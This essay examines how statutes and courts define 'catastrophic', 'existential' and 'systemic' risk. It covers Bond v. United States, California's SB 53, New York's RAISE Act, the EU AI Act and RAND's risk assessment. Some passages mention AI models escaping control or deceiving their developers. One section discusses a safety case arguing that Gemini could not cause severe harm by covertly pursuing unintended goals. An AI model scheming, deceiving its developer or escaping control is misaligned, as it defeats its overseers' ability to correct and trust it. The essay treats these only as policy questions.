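Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. The Washington Post reported that Bond tried to poison the friend 24 times over several months by putting toxic chemicals on the friend's doorknob, car and mailbox. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a law that Congress passed to implement the treaty against chemical weapons.

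That law's definition of a chemical weapon covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals, unless the user has a peaceful purpose. Read literally, it includes what Bond did, but also much smaller crimes. Chief Justice John Roberts complained that such a reading would make it "a federal offense to poison goldfish" (quoted in Liptak, 2014, *Chemical Weapons Treaty Does Not Apply to Petty Crimes*).

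In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court overturned the conviction. All nine justices agreed on the result, but only six accepted Roberts's reasoning. He found the definition ambiguous on three grounds, which Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS reads chemical weapons statute narrowly, avoiding constitutional issue* (2014) quotes: the definition was improbably broad for the term "chemical weapon", reading it without limits would have serious consequences, and a law based on a treaty about warfare and terrorism had no apparent need to cover so much. Because states normally deal with local crimes, Roberts wanted a clear indication that Congress had meant the law to cover them, and he found none.

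He then considered the defined term itself and concluded that an "educated user of English" would not say that Bond's crime involved a chemical weapon. According to Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014), he relied on *Johnson v. United States* (2010) for the principle that a court can consult the ordinary meaning of a defined term when the definition is ambiguous. In *Johnson*, the Court had to decide what "physical force" meant in a definition of "violent felony". It took the word "violent" as a sign that a slight touch was not enough.

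Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond, but he agreed on constitutional grounds that she should go free. *Scalia Schools Roberts On Statutory Interpretation* (Blackman, 2014) quotes him as writing that no court or commentator "since Aristotle" had suggested that ordinary meaning should prevail over the unambiguous words of a definition. If it did, there would be little point in writing definitions. Scalia also worried that judges could now call any law ambiguous if they thought its consequences were too broad. Marquette Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) raises a related objection, that a definition this broad was already the clear statement Roberts was looking for.

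*Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (Dorf, 2014) defends the majority on this point. A doctor might tell a patient with a sprained ankle to ice it, adding that anything very cold will do. The patient knows that the doctor wants to reduce the swelling without freezing the skin, and so understands that the instruction covers a bag of frozen spinach but not an object chilled almost to absolute zero, although both are very cold. Scalia accepted that context matters to meaning, and Dorf argues that the problem a legislature was addressing is part of the context. Judges need that context even more than patients do, since they usually can't ask the legislature a follow-up question.

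The example shows that context can limit a broad phrase, but it doesn't show that the defined word should limit it. The doctor did not define anything, and the patient relies on the purpose of the advice. Roberts could have reached his result from the treaty's purpose and the role of the states alone. Dorf also leaves open whether the majority applied the principle correctly to Bond herself.

### Whether "catastrophic" can narrow a low threshold

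Following *Digital Realty*, a court would find that the accident meets the definition, because its 60 injuries exceed the threshold of 50. The company could cite *Bond*, but its argument would be weaker than Bond's was.

The definition of a chemical weapon was open-ended, so the justices could doubt that Congress had considered chemicals on a doorknob. A legislature that writes "more than 50" has clearly thought about where to set the threshold. A court that wanted a different threshold would also have no obvious number to choose, since ordinary English doesn't settle whether a catastrophe takes 100 injuries or 10,000. Roberts demanded a clear indication because he was concerned about federal law taking over the work of the states, and that concern doesn't arise when a state regulates companies under its own law. State courts have final authority over what state statutes mean, so judges in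 California could follow either case or neither.

The company would do better to focus on words that the definition leaves vague, such as "serious injury". It could cite *Johnson* and argue that a broken wrist is not serious enough, because the term being defined is "catastrophic". Scalia wrote the opinion in *Johnson*, and a judge who shares his objection to *Bond* could still accept this argument, because the ordinary word would clarify an unclear phrase rather than override a clear one.

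The same approach would help less with a qualitative risk word such as "material", because "catastrophic" describes how bad an outcome is, not how likely. One lawyer could argue that only a substantial chance of harm deserves such a strong label, and another that even a small chance matters when the harm is so great.

*Bond* would matter more if Congress made it a crime to create a "catastrophic risk" and defined the term as "any risk of harm to a large number of people". That definition would cover a caterer who served undercooked chicken at a wedding, but a court would have much the same reasons as in *Bond* to doubt that Congress meant the law to apply.

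Ordinary meaning is less likely to widen a definition than to narrow it. In *Digital Realty*, the definition was narrower than the ordinary word, and Somers lost even though many people would have called him a whistleblower. In *Bond*, the definition was broader than the ordinary word. The Court chose the narrower result both times, which makes the two cases easier to reconcile. Similarly, a gradual disaster that the phrase "single incident" excludes would probably stay excluded, even if everyone called it a catastrophe.

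Courts outside the United States also use ordinary meaning. Tobia, in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), cites a comparative study of countries including Argentina, Finland and Germany, and a reviewer of that study who concluded that every legal system recognises the importance of ordinary meaning. But this concerns interpretation in general and doesn't show whether a German court would agree with Roberts or Scalia about a defined word.

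### Readers who see a definition without the word

Judges can decide how much weight a definition should have, but finding out how it affects readers takes experiments. None of the experiments described here used the terms "existential risk" or "catastrophic risk". Most used everyday words, and some used legal ones.

Tobia came close to testing what happens when a definition fully replaces a word. In the first experiment, 206 people recruited online judged whether each of ten things, such as a car, an airplane and a toy car, belonged to a category. One group judged whether each thing was a vehicle. The other two groups judged whether it was an "ailac", a made-up word that kept them from relying on what they already knew about vehicles. One of these groups read a dictionary definition of "vehicle" ("a means of carrying or transporting something", or "an agent of transmission") and was told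 that it defined "ailac". The other was given words and sentences that often surround "vehicle" in a large collection of news text.

On these ten items, people given the definition mostly agreed with people who relied on their ordinary understanding. The differences grew when Tobia gave 25 items to 96 American judges, 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 201 members of the public. Most of the judges who used the definition counted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder as a vehicle, though few people would call it one in ordinary speech. Of these judges, 32.3% counted a pair of crutches, compared with 8.3% of the judges who considered the word "vehicle" itself. Nearly all of those with the definition counted a canoe, while those who relied on their ordinary understanding were about evenly divided.

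The news text led to the opposite mistake. Every judge in the ordinary group said that a bus is a vehicle, but only 68% of the judges using the news text did, and nearly all of those judges said that bicycles and airplanes are not vehicles. A final experiment with 2,835 people and ten words, including "weapon", "labor" and "furniture", also found large differences between the methods.

Tobia estimates that someone who relied only on a dictionary or only on text searches would usually get the ordinary meaning wrong 20% to 35% of the time. One version of this calculation counts anyone who disagrees with the majority of the ordinary group as wrong. By that measure, about half of the ordinary group is also wrong about the canoe, so part of the error rate reflects disagreement that exists even without a definition.

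Another experiment suggests why the definition covered so much. Tobia asked people how far each of the original ten items was "technically" a vehicle and how far it was a "prototypical" one. The verdicts of people using the definition correlated at 0.95 with the "technically" ratings, but at only 0.58 with the "prototypical" ones. Ten items are few for a correlation, but the pattern is plausible. A reader who sees only a statute's definition may likewise accept the 60 injuries as technically catastrophic, while one who sees only the word "catastrophic" pictures a ruined city.

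Such a gap is not necessarily an error, since a legislature may want a term to mean something unusual. It matters more how people read the definition and the familiar word together, as they appear in a real statute, but no group in these experiments saw both. A researcher could test whether "catastrophic" affects how people read its definition by showing everyone the same definition, but as the meaning of "catastrophic risk" for half of them and "ailac risk" for the other half. If fewer people in the first group thought that the 60 injuries qualified, the familiar word would be narrowing the definition, as it did for Roberts.

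### Readers who expect a special legal meaning

Lay readers may not assume that a word in a law has its everyday meaning. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, by Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse, reports five studies with 4,365 participants in the United States. Participants thought legal experts had special knowledge of what legal words mean, and deferred to their interpretations. Participants also paid attention to whether a word appeared in a law or elsewhere, and whether it was an everyday word or a legal one.

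According to one abstract of the article, its main finding is that people regularly take terms in law to have technical legal meanings, "not ordinary ones". Another version says, more cautiously, "not only ordinary ones", which fits better with the finding that the type of word matters. A reader is more likely to suspect a special meaning in a word like "tribunal" than in one like "catastrophic".

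If the finding carries over, lay readers would not be surprised that a law defines "catastrophic risk" in its own way, which supports *Digital Realty*. But even readers who correctly guessed that the legislature had a special sense in mind could not guess "more than 50 people" and would still have to find the definition. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* raises this as a problem for judges who justify ordinary meaning by saying that people deserve fair notice of what the law requires.

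In an earlier essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, the same team, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, gave hypothetical scenarios to 4,500 people, and to a sample of law students, to see which of the courts' traditional rules of interpretation match how people read. They found that ordinary people tend not to take rules literally. Such readers might accept that a law gives "chemical weapon" a special meaning but still refuse to apply it to a doorknob. This result differs from the team's later finding but is compatible with it, because people can expect a definition and also expect it to have sensible limits.

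### Lawyers and lay readers

Legal training made little difference to how people read the word "vehicle". In Tobia's study, judges, law students and members of the public gave very similar answers, with and without the definition, and all three groups were split over whether a canoe is a vehicle. The comparison matters because a definition that is clear to its drafter may not be clear to others if legal training changes how people read.

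Legal training mattered more for "intentionally". *Legal concepts and legal expertise* describes an experiment in which 774 laypeople, law students, other students and American judges rated whether someone had caused a harm intentionally. Some saw the question in an ordinary context and others in a legal one. Judges and law students together gave an average rating of 4.22 in the ordinary context and 3.62 in the legal one, so they seem to have had a stricter legal concept available. Neither the laypeople's ratings nor the other students' ratings differed significantly between the two contexts.

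The experiment also varied how bad the harm was. Worse harm raised the average rating in one of the untrained groups from 4.61 to 5.45, but barely changed the ratings of judges and law students. If this carried over to "foreseeable", a lay reader might call a risk foreseeable partly because the result would be terrible, and a lawyer might not. Participants were not randomly assigned to law school, so people who choose law may have differed from the start. But the other students are a useful comparison, since they were also in higher education but did not respond as the law students did.

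Nyarko and Sanga (2021), who developed a statistical test for whether two groups give a word different meanings, also found that judges and laypeople differ significantly over "reasonable" and "consent". These words, like "intentionally", have developed special meanings in law, whereas "vehicle" mostly has not. If that pattern holds, lawyers and lay readers should roughly agree about "catastrophic" on its own and disagree more about "material" and "foreseeable", which lawyers see constantly in other settings.

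Lawyers favour a rule's text over its purpose more strongly than other people do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Laypeople also favour the text more when researchers pay them to coordinate their answers. This suggests that lawyers favour the text partly because they need to agree and everyone can see the text. The findings also suggest that a compliance lawyer would be quicker than most of the public to accept that 60 injuries make a catastrophe if the statute implies it.

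### Whether surveys can tell a court what a law means

Grove (2022) objects that many textualists and many other theorists regard interpretation as mainly normative. On this view, a judge works out how the law ought to be read, and a survey can't show whether the judge is right. Even if a survey showed that most people think a canoe isn't a vehicle, it wouldn't show that a court must agree with them.

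Lee and Mouritsen, who favour searching large collections of text, deny that surveys give special access to what competent speakers know about their language. They also criticise Tobia's experiments for leaving out the grammar and setting in which a word appears. This second criticism has some force, because Tobia asked whether a canoe is a vehicle, while a judge has to decide whether "no vehicles in the park" bans canoes from the lake. People might answer these questions differently.

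Tobia and colleagues reply that if ordinary meaning is relevant to interpretation, judges should look at evidence of how ordinary people understand legal rules. The scenarios in their Columbia essay concerned rules, not isolated nouns, which partly answers the complaint about context. The reply works well against judges who say they are reporting how the public understands a text, because that is a factual claim that a survey can contradict. It doesn't work against Grove's textualists, who don't make that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in the field often present their work as a supplement to traditional philosophical methods, not a replacement, and many of them conclude that the law should reject the lay view.

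Grove's objection is especially strong when a statute defines the word. How far a definition should override ordinary meaning depends on the authority of legislatures and the role of judges, so polling people about the doorknob case would not have settled the question for Roberts and Scalia. But a survey could still help the people writing the law. If nine in ten readers who saw the term "catastrophic risk" assumed that an accident with 60 injuries fell outside the law, a judge following *Digital Realty* would still apply the definition, but the legislature would have learned that its label misleads most readers.

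## How enacted definitions have been read in practice

Congress put "existential risk" into federal law in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Whoever carried out the assessment would have to decide what the Act's definitions meant.

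The U.S. Code defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ..." and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of anything "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition contains a number of deaths, an amount of damage, a probability or a period of time.

The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", which can have "varying likelihood", and this wording seems to rule out any probability threshold. The definition does not mention extinction, despite the word "existential" in the label. It includes threats that could destroy critical infrastructure, which federal law defines by its importance to the United States. Under a literal reading, a cyberattack that destroyed the American power grid would be a global catastrophic and existential threat even if it harmed nobody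 abroad.

### How RAND filled the gaps

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the work to a centre run by the research organisation RAND. The centre's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), found that even "extinction" has more than one meaning. Some researchers require a population of zero, while others count a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, as the forecasting tournament did. People also disagree about whether humanity would survive if everyone uploaded their minds to computers or lost their free will to some manipulative force.

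Willis and colleagues looked beyond deaths, at well-being and the stability of institutions, instead of choosing between these views. That is a sensible way to plan for disasters, but it doesn't settle what "extinction" means. They also describe existential risk as involving a "permanent, unrecoverable end of human potential", which is close to Bostrom's definition and broader than the one Congress enacted. They knew the enacted definition, since they quote it accurately in the same chapter, but the scholarly meaning still influenced how they used the term.

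To interpret "set back", they turned to the Act's definition of a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to things like the economy, "national morale" or government "in an area". The definition helps identify which kinds of harm count, but not how large they must be, since a hurricane can force mass evacuations without setting back civilisation globally.

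Willis and colleagues also thought the phrase pointed to "civilization collapse", a term that does not appear in the Act's definitions. They took collapse to mean a relatively rapid breakdown of society and politics, usually with many deaths, economic decline and the disintegration of government. But they wanted to include slow disasters too, such as a collapse that follows years of building AI into critical infrastructure. Including these was a choice of interpretation, because the Act refers to "events or incidents", which could suggest something sudden.

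Willis and colleagues considered a numerical threshold for a global catastrophe from a paper submitted to the United Nations' disaster office. The threshold is more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, which is about 200,000 times the deaths, and 10,000 times the damage, needed to meet California's definition of a "catastrophic risk". Even so, it may be too low for a global catastrophe, because cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, while civilisation carries on. Willis and colleagues inferred that the threshold was meant for new events, and used it alongside other measures.

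Their framework has four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and reduced human capability, which includes losses of health and of control over one's surroundings. They argue that something could be catastrophic with relatively few deaths if it brought civil society to a halt. The framework divides deaths into four bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", but does not specify the band at which a catastrophe begins.

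This broad reading affected the choice of hazards less than one might expect. Willis and colleagues took their six hazards from the Act's list of examples: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The list refers to "emerging technologies", which they narrowed to AI and synthetic biology, covering synthetic biology under pandemics. Congress offered these only as examples, so the assessment could have included others, such as severe solar storms or permanent world dictatorship. Neither has a chapter, and solar storms appear only in an illustration of how to manage risks.

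The list also included some events too small to meet the definition. An asteroid about 30 metres across can devastate a city, and one that size hits roughly every century. Global devastation takes an asteroid about 3 kilometres across, which hits roughly every 10 million years. Willis and colleagues covered both. They paid more attention to the phrase "at the global scale" when they assessed climate change, classing 2°C of warming as catastrophic locally and regionally but not globally.

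The broad reading mattered in the assessment of each hazard. For AI, the possible consequences include unstable government and "human disempowerment". Neither requires anyone to die, so a framework limited to deaths would have excluded both.

The Act asked for estimates of likelihood where these were feasible and credible. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supervolcano erupting at about 1 in 15,000 a year. For nuclear war this century, they reported published estimates ranging from negligible to over 80%. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They explain that the evidence is often too thin for credible estimates, and that comparing such different hazards by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Because the Act set no probability threshold, they could still assess AI. A threshold of one in a million would have forced them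 to decide whether AI qualified before they had the evidence.

The Act defines existential risk and global catastrophic risk separately, but readers can still merge them. Pielke's article about the assessment quotes both definitions, but its title, *Global Existential Risks*, combines the two terms.

### California's definition, clause by clause

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, has a much longer definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a specified amount of harm through a single incident in which the model does one of the things listed in the law. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

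The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material", but it uses "material" elsewhere, as in a "material modification" to a safety plan. There the word probably means "important enough to matter". Under that reading, even a small chance of enormous harm could count as material.

Large developers interpret the law's wording first, because they must set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer with a defensible reading of "material" therefore has some protection, even if a court later prefers another reading.

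A developer can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause. If a terrorist uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent, the terrorist is the main cause of the deaths, but the developer may still have contributed materially by releasing the model.

**More than 50 people.** The most natural reading lets deaths and serious injuries add up, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would qualify.

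The threshold of more than one billion dollars counts damage to property or its loss. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. A cyberattack that destroyed $200 million of data and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion would fall well short of the threshold.

The grammar leaves some doubt about whether "a single incident" applies to deaths and injuries or only to property damage. If it applied only to property damage, a risk of 51 deaths would count even if the model did nothing on the list. The phrase probably applies to both, because otherwise the list would not limit which deadly risks count.

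It is also unclear when several harms count as a single incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether repeated instances of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across separate deployments of a model. Suppose a model gives ten unconnected people the same instructions for making a poison, and each kills six people. The 60 deaths exceed the threshold only if they count as one incident.

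The listed conduct includes helping with weapons of mass destruction and escaping control. It also includes cyberattacks and four crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft), but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Conduct counts as one of these crimes if a human who did the same thing would be guilty of it.

This test may exclude accidents. Suppose a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 60 people. A human who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder, and manslaughter isn't on the list. Although 60 deaths is enough harm to qualify, the risk would fall outside the definition unless the model had also escaped control. However, the legislature mentioned "malfunctions" in its findings, and the law requires courts to interpret it liberally, so a court might look for a way to include the case.

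The definition excludes risks that come from information already public in a "substantially similar form", from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information could be hard to apply. If a model assembles a recipe from forty published papers, readers might disagree about whether the result is substantially similar to what was already available.

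SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" again in its whistleblower protections. The wording is nearly identical, but it refers to "foundation models", a broader category that includes models trained with less computing power. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a model that the company does not have to assess. But to report a danger rather than a violation of the law, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. Because the definition of catastrophic risk adds the words "foreseeable" and "material", the employee has to apply all four words together, without a probability for any of them.

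There is little official guidance on this so far. California's annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblowing start in January 2027. Its Department of Technology must also recommend updates to some definitions each year, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them.

### From 100 people to 50

An earlier draft had a higher severity threshold but was broader in other ways. The table compares the enacted law with the July 8 draft, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

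| Part of the definition | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model carries one out or helps with one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
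| Falls in share value | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which records the bill's progress, lists amendments on July 17 and September 2. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 version, already gives the number as 50, so the change happened on one of those dates.

Lowering the number from 100 to 50 broadened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the ways the bill had been narrowed to address its opponents' concerns. The list omits the lowered number because it covers only changes that narrowed the bill.

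The change in how the definition treats cyberattacks may matter more than the change in the number. If a criminal gang directed an AI model throughout an attack on hospitals that killed 500 people, the July draft would have covered it, because the model helped. The enacted definition probably wouldn't, because people were overseeing the model. Someone who compared only the numbers would conclude that the law had become broader, and would miss this likely exclusion.

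The September analysis also quotes an objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that the definition was vague and covered models "materially likely" to cause harm. Those words are in neither the July definition nor the enacted one, both of which refer to a "foreseeable and material risk". The group may have been quoting another draft, but if it was paraphrasing "material", it changed the meaning, since "likely" suggests a much higher probability to many readers. The group also thought that changing "critical risk" to "catastrophic risk" in the bill left the underlying problem unchanged.

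### New York adopts the same words

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally used the term "critical harm". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), this meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, from certain conduct by a model.

In 2026 the legislature passed a bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. The new definition of "catastrophic risk", quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, has the same risk words, causal link and thresholds as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two definitions as the same. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

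New York broadened its definition by lowering the number of people who must be harmed and by replacing "probable consequence" with "foreseeable and material". The Future of Privacy Forum had considered the earlier wording narrower than California's.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York also adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident". This includes cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody has been hurt. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident in California but only 72 hours in New York, which makes the same vague wording harder to apply there.

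Companies benefit from having a single definition to follow. But courts in New York don't have to follow California's courts on what "material" means, so the same wording could still come to mean different things in the two states. The adoption is weak evidence that New York's legislators thought 50 was a better number than 100, since they may have just wanted the laws to match.

### The European Union's "systemic risk"

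The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

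A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies more detail. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the four risks to which the Code gives special attention: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. California's list has no equivalent of manipulation. Under the Code, companies define their own tiers of systemic risk based on what their models can do, so they have much the same freedom to interpret the term as developers in California.

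Zhang and colleagues call these four "catastrophic risk categories". Their word describes how bad a harm is, whereas the Act's word, "systemic", describes how it spreads. Willis and colleagues also note that not every systemic risk is severe enough to be a global catastrophe. A model that subtly manipulated millions of voters might pose a systemic risk without killing anyone.

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues define catastrophes as exceptionally destructive events that persistently affect many people over a wide area. In a footnote, they put the minimum at "dozens of casualties or billions of dollars worth of damage" and call this consistent with California's SB 53. The numbers are similar, but SB 53's definition does not require the harm to last or to cover a wide area.

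### Five outcomes under the statutes

The table applies these laws to the five outcomes used earlier to compare the scholarly definitions. It assumes that a frontier AI model causes each outcome in a single incident, and that the risk was foreseeable and material.

| Outcome | 2022 Act: existential | 2022 Act: global catastrophic | California and New York | EU: systemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the conduct is listed | Yes |
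| 90% die and civilisation recovers in 500 years | No | Yes | Yes, if the conduct is listed | Yes |
| 4,000 people survive and never recover | Depends on "extinction" | Yes | Yes, if the conduct is listed | Yes |
| Billions live under a permanent world dictatorship | No | Probably | Depends on how it begins | Probably |
| An accident kills 60 people | No | No | Only if the conduct is listed | Unclear |

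An outcome that leaves 4,000 survivors meets the Act's definition of existential risk only if "extinction" includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Willis and colleagues left open whether it does.

The dictatorship is hard to fit into the state laws because losing one's freedom is neither an injury nor damage to property. It could still qualify if the takeover killed more than 50 people, or if the regime seized more than $1 billion of property, provided the model's conduct was on the list. The EU's definition fits better because it mentions fundamental rights.

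If a nuclear war or a supervolcano caused the same outcomes without AI being involved, only the 2022 Act would apply, because it covers those outcomes whatever their cause.

### One-sentence summaries of SB 53

Many people learn about a law from a summary. The table compares six one-sentence summaries with the enacted wording. The last summary describes New York's amended definition, which uses the same words.

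| Source | People harmed | Risk words | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted text | Death or serious injury, more than 50 | Foreseeable and material | Materially contribute |
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | More than 50 deaths | None | Would result in |
| Davis Wright Tremaine | 50+ deaths | None | None |
| MultiState | Serious injury to more than 50 | None | Causing |
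| Johnson | Death or injury of 50 or more | None | Ability to cause |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Death or serious injury, more than 50 | Foreseeable, material | Will result in |
| Cooley | Death or serious injury, more than 50 | Foreseeable and material | None |

The summaries come from a range of informed writers. Law firms wrote two of them, Cooley's article and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState (2025) tracks state legislation, and Johnson wrote *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* for the news site CalMatters. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* is for readers interested in AI safety. The committee's summary comes from the opening of its September analysis, which gives the full definition later.

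These examples weren't chosen at random, so they can't show how often summaries change the meaning. The writers had good reasons to be brief, and leaving something out is not necessarily a mistake.

Changing "more than 50" to "50 or more" hardly matters, since it affects only an incident with exactly 50 victims. Mentioning only deaths matters more, because a reader could conclude that the definition excludes a chemical attack that seriously injures 500 people but kills nobody.

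Four of the six summaries leave out "foreseeable and material", the only words in the definition that limit how likely the harm must be. Without them, a reader could think the law covers any chance of such harm, however small. In Johnson's version, a catastrophic risk is a model that "demonstrates the ability" to cause the harm. That shifts attention from how likely the harm is to what the model can do. A model might be able to help build a weapon but be very unlikely to do so because it has strong safeguards.

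"Will result in" may also suggest a closer causal link than "materially contribute". A reader might doubt that releasing a model "results in" deaths when a terrorist made the weapon and chose to use it. The AI Safety Newsletter's version keeps the words about risk but could therefore make the definition sound narrower than it is.

Summaries also go out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's article contrasts California's threshold of "50+ deaths" with New York's "100+ deaths". New York's original text did use that threshold, but anyone who relies on the article now will wrongly think that the two laws' thresholds still differ.

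### Reviewers who had to define "severe harm"

Readers outside government face the same problem when a company uses a term without defining it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

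The safety case didn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which closely resembles the wording of the 2022 Act. It added that society, not the company, should decide whether a particular harm is severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) replies that, without a consensus in society, the company has to make clear what scale of harm its argument covers. These positions are compatible, because a developer can state which harms its argument covers without claiming to decide what everyone else should call severe.

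The reviewers therefore chose their own definition, which requires a single incident to cause losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The range of deaths is a little unclear, since a threshold normally needs only a lower limit.

The reviewers' choice affected one of their main criticisms. Google DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause it. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which ordinary mistakes did great damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error.

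The CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' definition, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half of their $1 billion threshold. If severe harm means significant harm to humanity, probably neither case qualifies. Google DeepMind's claim about human employees could then be true under the company's definition but false under the reviewers'.

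## How a statute could define these risks

How broad a definition should be depends on what the law uses it for. If a legislature tells an agency to study global catastrophic risks, an overly broad definition makes analysts waste some time on hazards that turn out not to matter. If it fines companies for creating such risks, an overly broad definition punishes people for things they had no reason to think the law covered. A broad and slightly vague definition is therefore acceptable in a law that requires study, but a law that imposes penalties should use one that a company can apply before it acts. Duties to plan and report, which make up much of California's SB 53, fall somewhere in between.

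Because direct evidence is so scarce, the advice on most drafting choices rests on argument or on findings from other fields.

### The label and the outcome

A legislature could choose a dramatic label, such as "catastrophic risk", or a neutral one, such as "covered risk". The dramatic label helps readers see roughly what the law is for. But it may lead them to overlook the smaller disasters that the definition includes, and after *Bond* a court might use the label to narrow a vague definition. A neutral label avoids both problems, though journalists would probably replace it with a dramatic one. A plain description seems best, such as "extinction risk" for a law that covers extinction or "mass-casualty risk" for one that covers events with more than 50 deaths. The evidence for this is indirect, since the experiments that separated a word from its definition used words like "vehicle".

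Whatever term a statute uses, the drafter should define the catastrophe first and then define the risk as a chance of it. This takes one extra line and would avoid the redundancy in SB 53's phrase "potential for catastrophic risks".

IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts two ways to define the outcome. A definition based on the extinction of our species has objective criteria, while one based on the potential of "intelligent life" is normative. The scope of the second is also unclear, because readers could disagree about whether intelligent life would survive a volcanic winter that killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. These problems and the objection in *Democratising Risk* to contested ethical assumptions count heavily against putting "potential" in a statute, because a judge would have to decide what humanity ought to become.

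A legislature that wants to cover more than extinction can describe the other outcomes. For example, it could define a permanent dictatorship as "a government that controls most of the world and that its subjects have no realistic means of replacing". This definition leaves some borderline cases unclear, but a court could hear evidence on whether a government meets it.

### Severity and permanence

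A statute can define a severity threshold with a number or a description. A description such as "significantly harm civilization" is good enough for a study, but a company facing a penalty would have to guess what it covers. A number is clearer, and the right one depends on the law's purpose. RAND considered a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, which *Extinction of the human species* credits to Bostrom and Ćirković. That threshold would be far too high for a law meant to make companies prevent chemical attacks.

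Any numerical threshold leaves out serious harm just below it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of a security breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither of California's thresholds. They point to the European Union's rules for financial firms, which set several thresholds for smaller harms, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of over 24 hours. Such thresholds suit a duty to report, because reporting takes little effort. But a legislature that adopted them should call the events they cover "serious incidents", since calling them catastrophes would stretch the word even further.

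Inflation also lowers the real value of a threshold set in dollars. At 3% a year, $1 billion loses half its value in about 24 years, so the statute should index the amount to inflation.

Permanence would be hard to prove in court, as Greaves's example of a dictatorship that might yet fall shows. Ord does not specify how small the chance of recovery must be, writing "I leave the thresholds vague" (quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). That vagueness is acceptable in a book, but a penalty clause would have to state the threshold.

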